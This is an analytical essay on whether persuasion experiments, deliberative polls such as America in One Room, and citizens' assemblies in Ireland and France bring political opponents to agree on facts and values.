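Suppose two people consider a factual claim, such as that a carbon tax would cut emissions substantially. One gives it a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

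new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The doubter's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 0.33, and the believer's rise from 4 to 8, a probability of 0.89. Their odds double again with each further independent piece of evidence of the same strength.

| Pieces of evidence | Doubter | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
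| 3 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

After one piece of evidence, the two have moved by similar amounts and the gap between them has hardly changed. A researcher who stopped there would report parallel updating. After five pieces, they nearly agree. Most persuasion experiments resemble the first step because they give people a single article or a pair of videos. Parallel movement in these experiments therefore does not rule out later agreement about the facts.

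But the two must also read the evidence in the same way. In the 2019 draft, Coppock describes sceptics who give climate change a probability of 1%. They think scientists would report warming with a probability of 0.99 if it was happening and 0.98 if it wasn't, so a report of warming raises their probability to only 1.01%. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues have shown that people who are even slightly unsure how to interpret evidence, and unsure in different ways, may never agree, however much of it they see.

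Political scientists have therefore argued over whether parallel movement is a sign of bias. Larry Bartels thought it was, because people who see the same evidence and interpret it the same way should end up agreeing. John Bullock replied that this holds only if the thing they are estimating doesn't change. How well a party governs does change, so old evidence goes out of date, and two people trying to estimate it may never accumulate enough evidence to agree.

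Even if people come to agree on the facts, Bayes' rule doesn't change the weights they give their values. The two people who weighed emissions and household budgets differently would still be 3 points apart no matter how many more studies confirmed the carbon tax's effects.

### When people learn the facts and keep their policy views

Guess and Coppock asked participants in the death penalty study whether executions reduce crime and whether they supported the death penalty. They compared people who read two studies finding that executions reduce crime with people who read two finding the opposite. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, belief that executions reduce crime was about one point higher in the first group. Support for the death penalty was 0.68 points higher in that group among supporters, but only 0.23 points higher among opponents.

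So both sides learned about the same amount, but what they learned mattered less to the opponents. The most likely explanation is that many of them object to execution for reasons unrelated to crime, such as the risk of killing an innocent person or the belief that the state should not kill. How great that risk is is partly a factual question, so the experiment doesn't show that the remaining disagreement is all about values.

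Experiments on inequality raise the same difficulty. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave Americans information about inequality, including where their own household stood in the income distribution. Participants became much more concerned about inequality, but their views on taxes and benefits barely changed. The exception was the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances. Support for it roughly doubled when participants learned how few estates pay it.

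The facts about inequality described a problem, whereas the fact about the estate tax described what a policy does and to whom. In the simple model, only the estate tax fact directly changes beliefs about a policy's effects. Kuziemko and colleagues found that distrust of government explained part of the weak response to the facts about inequality. Someone shocked by inequality may keep the same attitude to a policy because she doubts that the government would spend the money well. That doubt is also a factual belief, so better evidence about government programmes might still change her attitude.

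*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven survey experiments conducted over eleven years. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, so the researchers told some participants the true share. Those participants' estimates became more accurate, but their attitudes towards immigration hardly changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that worry about immigration may lead people to exaggerate the number, rather than the other way round. If so, their attitudes did not depend on the belief that the researchers corrected.

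Disagreement that remains after people learn one fact isn't necessarily a difference in values. To come close to showing that it is, an experiment would have to correct the beliefs people give as their own reasons, check that the correction succeeded, and measure the disagreement that remained.

### Simulating a fully informed public

Bartels (1996) simulated the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 as if everyone voted like the best-informed people of the same background. On average, an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what the simulation predicted. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

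Scott Althaus applied a similar method to survey questions about policy in the late 1990s. He found that ignorance distorts measured public opinion partly because some groups know less about politics than others and are also more likely to answer "don't know", so surveys represent their wishes less well. His simulated public was more liberal than the real one on many social issues, but more sceptical of government intervention in the economy.

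These simulations use short factual quizzes to measure how well informed people are. A person who can name the majority party in Congress may know no more than others about the effects of a tariff. People who follow politics also learn which opinions go with their party, so the difference between well-informed and ill-informed Democrats may come partly from group cues rather than knowledge of policies. The method also assumes that information would affect people who avoid politics the same way it affects people who seek politics out. The results give good reason to think ignorance changes votes and opinions, but they can't show whether informed people's values converge, because the method assumes away differences in values.

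### The dispute over Coppock's findings

After publishing his book, Coppock invited five political scientists to discuss it in writing without him. The transcript, *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), opens with Diana Mutz asking how the book could offer any hope of consensus if the two sides' views move in parallel and so never meet. Jamie Druckman agreed that the original gaps would largely remain. Andrew Little pointed out that the classic results in which Bayesian reasoners come to agree are usually about facts, and Druckman said that people could reach consensus on a policy only if their different values didn't matter.

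Coppock doesn't really contest this in his drafts. He concludes that "the other side is persuadable" and that arguing with opponents is worthwhile even if it changes their minds only a little. He doesn't claim that they will end up agreeing.

Sides asked whether changes should still count as parallel when information moves both parties the same way but moves one of them two or three times as far. Such changes may bring the parties together or drive them apart, with very different political consequences. The flat-tax article is close to such a case. Coppock answers that comparisons of size depend on the scale. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, but relative to where each party began, it rose by 65% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans. Coppock's point is fair, but it also weakens the claim that the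 two sides move by "about the same amount". Percentage points would be the natural measure in a referendum on same-sex marriage, where each vote counts once, and on that measure the parties moved further apart.

Little also argued that Coppock's experiments show less about motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one prefers, than the book suggests. Such reasoning might weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it, which could explain why people don't converge. Coppock concedes in the 2019 draft that his experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not how. He thinks both Bayesian and motivated reasoning can be made to fit almost any result.

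Mutz complained that experimenters seldom check whether participants believed the information they were given. Without that check, a researcher who sees no change in attitudes can't tell whether people disbelieved the facts or believed them but found them irrelevant, and only the second would point to a difference in values.

The sharpest disagreement was about what happens outside experiments. Sides showed a Gallup chart of Republicans and Democrats moving apart on many issues over the years, and suggested that group cues dominate most of politics. He added that participants in survey experiments have to read material they might otherwise ignore. Druckman replied that arguments can persuade people even when their party leaders oppose them, and cited a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand.

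Little saw no contradiction between the chart and the experiments, because partisans may be seeing different information. In the example above, if the believer sees only one piece of evidence for the claim and the doubter sees only one equally strong piece against it, the believer moves from 0.8 to 0.89 and the doubter from 0.2 to 0.11, though both have responded correctly to what they saw. Coppock similarly thinks long-run opinion trends could reflect unequal exposure to arguments, group cues, or people switching to the party that shares their views.

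Sides mentioned deliberative polls, where people who disagree do receive the same information and where attitudes have changed. He wanted researchers to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the discussion.

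## Testing what moderated discussion does

A control group can show that a deliberative poll changed people's views, but not which part of the event changed them. To find out, researchers have varied who talks to whom or delayed the discussion of one subject.

### What each part of the design is for

Organizers draw a random sample because an open invitation tends to attract people who are older and already engaged in the issue, as Lindell (2023) notes in *Internal dynamics at work*. They survey the sample before sending out any reading material, to record what people already think. They then assign people to small groups at random, which puts most participants in a room with people they would not normally talk to about politics.

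A trained moderator leads each group through the arguments for and against each proposal without revealing his or her own view. The group also agrees on questions for the experts. Because the questionnaires are confidential and the groups never vote or raise their hands, nobody has to announce a position or match anyone else's.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues give two reasons why they expected this design to bring political opponents closer. First, they draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a preferred conclusion from reasoning that aims at accuracy. People aim for accuracy more when they expect to have to justify their judgments. Second, they assume that many partisans have never seriously considered the other side's arguments and will move towards that side once they do. If that is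 right, discussion should narrow the gap most on subjects where each side has heard mainly its own case.

### America in One Room

America in One Room was an experiment in moderated discussion held in Dallas on 19–22 September 2019. NORC recruited 526 registered voters to attend and 844 others to serve as controls. The attendees discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the discussions, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

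The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as highly polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the rating scale and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most people in each party who took a position were on their party's side of the midpoint.

The researchers report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 more polarized proposals, though their tables show a narrower gap on 23. They report significant movement on 19, but on one of these, about a trade agreement, the narrowing itself was not significant. Only five of the 21 less polarized proposals showed significant narrowing. Together with the other 18, that makes 23 of all 47 proposals, or about half, on which the gap shrank by more than chance would explain.

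The average gap between the parties on the 26 polarized proposals fell by about a quarter, from 3.9 points to 3.0. It shrank by a third on immigration but by only 9% on the environment.

The two parties rarely moved towards each other. Fishkin and colleagues classify the movement on 21 of the 26 proposals as one-sided. On 19, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, though sometimes only slightly, and there was no proposal on which both moved significantly towards each other. This looks like the parallel movement in Coppock's persuasion experiments, except that the party that started further from the position both were moving towards often moved much more. Four proposals show how different the results could be.

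| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats, who already opposed the idea, came to oppose it more strongly. If Democrats' views had not changed, the gap between the parties would have fallen to 1.42 rather than 2.33.

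The Trans-Pacific Partnership is a trade agreement among 12 countries that excludes China. Both parties came to view it more favourably, but the gap between their average ratings narrowed by only half a point, which could be chance. The researchers still count this as depolarization, because their definition includes any case where both parties end up on the same side of the midpoint. By that definition, a proposal could count as depolarized even if the gap had grown. Measured by the share of each party in favour, though, the gap shrank from 43 percentage points to 26, as support rose from 66% to 88% among Democrats and from 23% to 62% among Republicans.

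The Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, lost a little support in both parties. It lost more among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew, though chance could explain the increase. The gap narrowed most on the proposal for newborns, known as baby bonds, because Democrats' support fell from 62% to 21%.

Fishkin links Republicans' shift on immigration to corrected facts about taxes and crime, according to Colorado Politics (2026). If he is right, Republicans changed their beliefs about immigration's effects but may have cared about taxes and crime as much as before. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals talked about the national debt. They may have learned what baby bonds would cost, or come to care more about debt. All 47 ratings are of policies, so they don't show which happened.

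### People who started at the ends of the scale

The researchers also looked separately at the partisans who had given a 0 or a 10, and found that they moved closer together on all 26 proposals. But regression to the mean would bring them closer even without discussion, because people who start at either end of the scale can only stay there or move inwards.

The control group can be used to correct for this. Controls who started at 0 or 10 could not move outwards either, so their drift shows how much movement to expect from a second questionnaire alone. Fishkin and colleagues subtracted this drift and still found significant narrowing on all 26 proposals. The sizes of the movements also suggest that error was not the main cause. On refugees, Republicans who started at 10 fell to 6.49 on average, while Democrats who started at 0 rose only to 0.73. Careless answers would probably have moved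 the two groups by more similar amounts.

The participants do not seem to have been more open-minded than the controls to begin with. The organizers asked both groups beforehand whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons and think clearly, and the two groups gave almost identical answers.

### Warmth towards the other party

Participants also rated their feelings towards each party on a 100-point scale. Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 13 points, from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose by 14, from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group hardly changed. The increase was largest among people who had given the most extreme answers on policy, although the most extreme group of Republicans had only ten members.

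Fishkin and colleagues explain the increase with the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis. Allport argued in 1954 that members of hostile groups come to like each other better when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have an institution's support. None of these conditions requires them to agree. In a deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics came to see each other as more trustworthy and more open to reason, which people can do while disagreeing about almost everything else. Participants in Dallas became warmer towards their opponents even though the two sides still differed by three points out of ten on the polarized proposals.

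### How much lasted

The organizers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. The participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the effect of the weekend seemed to have vanished. PolicyEd's video about the experiment, *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), reports that participants' feelings towards the other party had also mostly reverted a year later.

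Fishkin and colleagues do not think this undermines the method. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once participants return to their usual friends and news sources. The follow-up results are equally consistent with participants having partly adapted their views to the people around them during the discussions. Because the ten months included the start of a pandemic and a bitter election campaign, it is impossible to tell from the survey whether participants had forgotten the arguments or reconsidered their views.

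The participants' interest in politics lasted longer. They followed the campaign more closely than the controls, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 among controls. The researchers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", but their estimates account for only a small part of it. Changes in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people with moderate views.

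Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since repeated the exercise several times, much of it online. The third America in One Room, in 2023, covered elections and democratic reform. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an interview with the organizers, Fishkin describes large Republican movement towards voting rights for people with felony convictions, and Democratic movement towards audits of random samples of ballots. The parties stayed far apart on the Electoral College, which has recently favoured Republican candidates. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, attributed the gap to partisan interest. Briefing papers can't remove a conflict of interest, even between people with the same values.

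The organizers also reported less polarization after a statewide event, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how the lab convened 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss regulating algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

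In July 2026 the lab helped bring 400 first-time voters to Washington. The Hoover Institution, a co-host, published enthusiastic testimonials but no before-and-after figures. Participants also filled in a profile of their civic values, which covered tensions such as liberty versus equality. One participant said the profile revealed differences with friends whose opinions had seemed similar. Surveys limited to policy questions would not detect such differences.

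### When like-minded people talk

Discussion can also drive people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment held in the summer of 2005 with 63 people from Colorado, who were liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups of about six, each made up of people from only one of the cities. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative.

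Members of each group also became more alike. Opinions therefore converged within groups but diverged between the two cities, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which of these they measured. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more uniform, so a confidential questionnaire doesn't guarantee answers free of the group's influence.

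Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this group polarization and gives two reasons. People who already agree hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they adjust their positions to compare well with the others in the room. The Dallas design works against both by using mixed groups, balanced papers and no public vote. Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to the setting, in which people receive material on both sides. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues later looked for polarization in the small groups of 21 deliberative polls and found little sign of it.

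The Boulder and Dallas discussions differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. In a 2015 study, the Finnish political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped people who agreed about immigration, as in Colorado, but gave them balanced information, a moderator and rules for discussion. Participants who opposed immigration became more tolerant even when everyone else in their group opposed it. This suggests that good information and rules can prevent group polarization even when everyone in a group starts on the same side.

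Who takes part may still matter. Lindell describes a 2017 analysis that she and her colleagues published of Finnish discussions in which some participants moved further against immigration. One likely reason was that few immigrants took part. The Dallas participants were all registered voters, so none were undocumented immigrants, but many had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them.

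In 2023, Didier Caluwaerts and co-authors reviewed eighty papers on deliberation and polarization and found the evidence split about evenly on whether deliberation reduces polarization. We would expect an even split if researchers study many kinds of discussion, because so much depends on the setting. The split therefore doesn't show that a discussion like the one in Dallas is as likely to divide people as to unite them. Because the setting matters so much, anyone who claims that discussion brings people together should say who took part and what they had read.

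### Separating reading from talking

Fishkin and colleagues give three reasons for bringing people together rather than only sending them information. First, information alone may backfire among partisans, though later researchers could not reproduce this effect. Second, they want to know what people would think under good conditions, and balanced information is only one of those conditions. Third, people who received only information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all. They cite two experiments for this third reason, one in Connecticut and one in Tanzania.

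Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe the Connecticut experiment in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. In March 2002, 133 people from the New Haven area met for a weekend to discuss whether to expand passenger flights at the regional airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received briefing papers on both subjects beforehand. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups discussed the airport and the other half tax sharing. The participants then answered the whole questionnaire again before swapping subjects.

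At that point, everyone had received the same papers, but each half had discussed only one subject. The table shows how much people had changed since the first interview. The researchers scored attitudes from −1 to 1 and measured knowledge by the percentage of factual questions answered correctly.

| | Discussed this subject | Discussed the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from local control towards voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing | 0.313 | −0.012 |
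| Gain in knowledge of tax sharing | 40.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Shift from expanding the airport towards closing it to passenger flights | 0.168 | 0.085 |
| Gain in knowledge of the airport | 15.6 points | 8.8 points |

On tax sharing, the half who had the papers but had not yet discussed the subject did not change their minds. They moved by 0.318 after discussing it on Saturday afternoon and again, with everyone else, on Sunday. The other half had moved about as far between the first interview and the end of Saturday morning's session. Because the order was random, this is good evidence that the weekend sessions caused the change. On the airport, the difference between the two halves was small enough to be chance, and most of the change seems to have happened before anyone arrived.

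But this does not separate the effect of reading from the effect of talking. Each session included questions to a panel of experts as well as discussion in small groups, and Farrar and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two produced the effect. Measured knowledge of tax sharing had also risen little among people who had not yet discussed it, perhaps because many had not read the papers carefully. In the persuasion experiments, where participants read an article or watched a video on the spot, information often changed attitudes without any discussion. So the New Haven sessions may have worked partly by getting people to take in the facts.

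The researchers think opinions on the airport changed less because people had already thought about it. In the preceding year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports the same pattern across seven deliberative polls, with opinions changing less where participants knew more at the start (a correlation of −0.61).

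That is hard to reconcile with America in One Room, where Republicans moved furthest on immigration, one of the most familiar subjects in American politics. The two findings could both be right if how far people move depends on how much of the other side's case they have already heard. Readers of a newspaper that printed every common view of the airport would have had less to learn than partisans who had heard about immigration for years from one side.

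The other experiment took place in Tanzania, where Justin Sandefur and co-authors (2020) studied opinions on how the country should manage its natural gas. According to Fishkin and colleagues, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Together with the New Haven experiment, this suggests that an organized event has an effect that handing out information does not. It is still unclear whether that effect comes from argument, from the experts or from holding people's attention.

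### Whether discussion favours particular values

In 2010, John Gastil, Chiara Bacci and Michael Dollinger examined the results of earlier deliberative polls and found that participants tended to move towards policies that fit cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. These values emphasise people in other countries, equality and providing for needs jointly. If discussion only helped people apply the values they already had, one might instead expect opinions to shift in different directions on different subjects.

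Critics can take this as evidence that the organizers, who are mostly academics, write briefing papers that favour their own politics. The organizers reply that an advisory committee whose members hold differing views checks the papers, that the experts disagree with one another, and that participants rate the moderators as neutral. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

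The Dallas results only partly fit the pattern. On immigration and foreign policy, participants became more favourable to refugees and international agreements, as Gastil and his co-authors would predict. On the economy, they moved to the right overall. Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%, and Democrats also became less supportive of a wealth tax and free college tuition. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation can move people significantly in either direction, depending on the subject.

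This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the organizers always push people to the left. It is a weaker answer to the charge that their briefing papers are slanted, since the papers could lean left on immigration and right on the minimum wage. Balance also has no obvious definition. If most of the evidence about immigrants and crime points one way, a paper that gives both sides equal space will make the weaker case look stronger than it is, and a paper that presents the evidence in proportion will look biased to people on the weaker side. To test for slant directly, organizers could ask several committees with different politics to write briefing papers, assign the papers to groups at random, and see whether the groups reach different conclusions.

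Even if the papers are fair, participants may shift towards egalitarian policies because of what they learned about those policies rather than because their values changed. But Farrar and colleagues suspect that values sometimes do change, because participants start to think more about the public interest and less about their own interests.

The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* suggests a way to test whether discussion helps people see which policies serve their existing interests or leads them to give more weight to other people's. In the first case, their attitudes should become easier to predict from facts such as income or where they live, while in the second it may become harder. A town-by-town comparison in New Haven hints at what such a test might show. Residents of the city and of the surrounding towns, whose interests in sharing tax revenue presumably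 differed, changed their views in the same direction and by the same amount.

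## Judging citizens' assemblies on moral questions

Unlike a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly has to make recommendations, and some governments have asked for them on openly moral questions. The large majorities that result do not by themselves show that members' values converged. Two assemblies, on abortion in Ireland and on assisted dying in France, left records detailed enough to check whether members' values did converge.

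### The Irish assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, as Article 40.3.3. It recognised the right to life of the unborn and in effect banned abortion, and only another referendum could remove it. In 2016 a new minority government gave the question to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy. The government depended on an independent member of parliament who wanted action on abortion.

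*When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) describes how a market research company recruited the members. Its recruiters went door to door, filling quotas for sex, age, social class and region. They told people which subjects the assembly would discuss and turned away anyone who had campaigned on them or planned to. They did not select people by their views on abortion.

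Laffoy told a committee of the Irish parliament that the assembly discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). Members heard from 25 experts, from 17 advocacy groups on both sides, and from six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Laffoy chose experts who could give facts impartially, except on ethics, where she invited speakers to argue for and against abortion.

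On the last weekend, the members voted by secret ballot on a series of questions, and each result determined the next one.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | 87% against |
| Replace or amend it, or simply repeal it? | 56% for replacing or amending |
| What should the new text do? | 57% for letting parliament make the law on abortion |
| Allow abortion when there is a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life? | 99% in favour |
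| Allow it after rape? | 89% in favour |
| Allow it for a serious foetal abnormality that is unlikely to be fatal? | 80% in favour |
| Allow it for socio-economic reasons? | 72% in favour |
| Allow it without restriction as to reason? | 64% in favour |

The 87% majority on the first question included people who disagreed about a great deal. Someone who would allow abortion only after rape and someone who would allow it on request both had reason to vote against keeping the article in full. They split on the next question, and The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* describes heated exchanges after the result, on a day that Laffoy called "fraught".

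newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) points out that abortion was already legal when the woman's life was at risk, the case in which members voted almost unanimously to allow it. Members who voted to allow abortion for a given reason could also choose a 12-week limit, a 22-week limit or no limit, so even the 64% did not all want the same law.

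### What the Irish members thought before they voted

A majority at the end is evidence of convergence only if we know what people thought at the start. Farrell and his colleagues surveyed the members on the Saturday and Sunday of each weekend, but the organizers did not let them ask about abortion until the third weekend. From then on, the researchers asked how far members agreed that the constitutional position on abortion should remain as it was, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table groups the answers and adds their variance, with each answer scored from 1 to 5.

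| | Weekend 3, Sat | Weekend 3, Sun | Weekend 4, Sat | Weekend 4, Sun | Weekend 5, Sat | Weekend 5, Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For change | 55 | 63 | 69 | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Neither | 25 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Against change | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Variance | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.92 |

On the first of these Saturdays, 55 of the 63 members who took a side wanted change. That is 87%, the same share as in the ballot at least five weeks later. The majority existed well before the vote, and the main change was that undecided members joined it.

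Variance fell by a third between the first and last surveys, but on the morning of the voting weekend it was only 10% lower than at the start. Ten members opposed change that morning, compared with three at the end of the previous weekend. With so few opponents, variance depends heavily on which of them turned up. The last survey also came after the members had voted to remove the article, so some opponents may simply have accepted the result.

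Among the 74 members who answered both the first and last surveys, the shift towards change was larger than chance would explain. Members without a university degree moved more than the others. However, the study had no control group, and many members had no room to move further towards change.

Members were also asked, from the first weekend on, whether the constitution in general should change. The share who strongly agreed rose during every weekend and fell back before the next. It went from 16% to 33% on the first weekend, started the second at 19%, and ended the fifth at 45%. Members may have found the arguments most convincing while they were fresh, or the mood in the room may have influenced them. Either way, a survey taken on a Sunday afternoon would overstate how much of the change lasted even until the next meeting.

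### Whether the members resembled the public

According to The Irish Times' *The Citizens' Assembly*, opponents of abortion complained that the assembly was unrepresentative because the sample was too small and 11 counties had no members. A more serious problem is that few people who opposed change seem to have joined. On the first Saturday, 5% of members who answered the survey disagreed with changing the constitution in general, compared with 22% in a national poll that asked the same question. If members had been a random sample of the public, about 16 of the 75 who answered would have disagreed, but only four did.

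Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives stayed away because they felt out of step with the mood of the country. On abortion itself, the size of the imbalance depends on the poll. In the national survey, 23% said they would vote against repealing the amendment. The question described repeal as removing the right to life of an unborn child. In the Irish Times poll of March 2017, only 16% favoured keeping the amendment as it was, close to the 13% of members who voted to keep it.

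Organizers could reduce the problem by recruiting members partly based on their opinions, as the UK's Climate Assembly did. The members' starting opinions would then be closer to the public's, but the opponents who agreed to come might still hold their views less firmly than those who refused.

### Whether the referendum vindicated the assembly

In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the repeal of the Eighth Amendment. Farrell and colleagues say that the assembly reached the same conclusions as the general public, but the referendum's 66% and the assembly's 64% measure support for different proposals. *Reforming abortion law* (de Londras, 2018) explains that the referendum replaced the amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. The assembly's 64% voted for abortion without restriction as to reason. Voters knew that the government intended to allow this up to 12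 weeks, but a person could vote to let parliament decide and still want a stricter law.

Polls of people who had not deliberated also roughly predicted the referendum result. In the national telephone survey of early 2017, 38% said they would vote for repeal and 23% against. Excluding people who didn't know or wouldn't say, 62% were in favour, four points below the eventual result.

Even an exact match between the referendum result and the assembly's vote would not show that the assembly had found what informed citizens think, because most voters had not spent five weekends hearing evidence. The two groups might agree because the campaign informed voters too, or because the evidence made little difference to anyone. Likewise, a defeat in the referendum would not have shown that the members judged badly.

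Ireland's earlier referendum on same-sex marriage is a useful comparison because the public voted on nearly the same question as the Convention on the Constitution. The convention, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, voted 79% in favour in 2013. In the referendum two years later, 62% of voters were in favour, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026).

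The abortion assembly may have reflected a change in opinion that had already happened. In an exit poll at the February 2016 election, 46% of voters placed themselves between 7 and 10 on a scale where 10 meant abortion should be freely available to all women. Still, the assembly recommended a more liberal law than commentators had expected, and parliament largely followed its recommendations when drafting the details. The assembly probably influenced what politicians dared to propose more than what voters believed. People who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal, but they may have paid attention to it because they already wanted repeal.

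### The French convention on the end of life

In September 2022 President Macron announced a citizens' convention on the end of life, which met in Paris from December 2022 to April 2023. A 2016 French law lets doctors sedate patients until death if they have a short time to live and treatment can't relieve their suffering. The prime minister asked the convention whether the existing framework suited the situations people faced or needed changes.

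Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury, who evaluated the convention for the research institute CRÉDOC, report that recruiters dialled random telephone numbers and filled quotas for sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. An anti-poverty charity helped find people in hardship among its supporters. Managers and professionals still made up 18% of members, compared with 10% of the population. In *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volumes 1 and 2*, Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro also found too many well-educated people and too few disadvantaged ones.

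The 184 members met for 27 days over nine sessions. They spent six days learning about the subject, twelve deliberating, and nine agreeing on proposals and writing the report. They questioned nearly 60 experts and public figures, and many did their own research or visited palliative care wards between sessions.

Their report, published by the state advisory council that ran the convention (CESE, 2025), records that 76% voted to open access to assisted dying and 23% voted against. Assisted dying here includes assisted suicide, in which patients take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it to them.

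The two sides did not draw closer on this question in the convention's last weeks. An earlier vote, in February, was 75% in favour and 19% against, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*. As the number of people without a position fell, opponents gained more than supporters.

Yet when CRÉDOC surveyed the members afterwards, more than half of the 123 who replied said they had changed their minds during the convention. Many may have changed their minds before February, or only about the details. Others may have switched sides in opposite directions, leaving the totals almost the same. The survey relied on members' memories, so we can't tell from it whether their views were closer together at the end than at the start.

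### How the wording changed the number of opponents

The members voted on several questions about assisted dying, and each gave a different count of its opponents.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should access be opened? | 76% yes, 23% no |
| Which form is most suitable? | 40% assisted suicide or euthanasia, as the patient chooses; 28% assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception; 10% assisted suicide only; 3% euthanasia only; 18% opposed to opening access |
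| Should access be open with conditions? | 71% yes, 15% no, 14% opposed to opening access |
| Should access be open without conditions? | 22% yes, 65% no, 13% opposed to opening access |

The apparent fall in opposition from 23% to 13% doesn't mean that arguments were winning people over. An opponent of assisted dying could truthfully answer "no" to the last two questions instead of choosing the separate answer for opponents. On the second question, some opponents may have picked the form of assisted dying they disliked least.

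The second question also shows that a majority can depend on how the answers are grouped. The members' report combines the first two options into a 68% majority for a model that includes both assisted suicide and euthanasia, though neither option had a majority alone. Some members saw a moral difference between the two options and wanted euthanasia to remain an exception, so that medical staff would not be too involved in patients' deaths.

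Having to make a recommendation encourages such combinations. The Irish members' decision to leave abortion law to parliament was a similar compromise.

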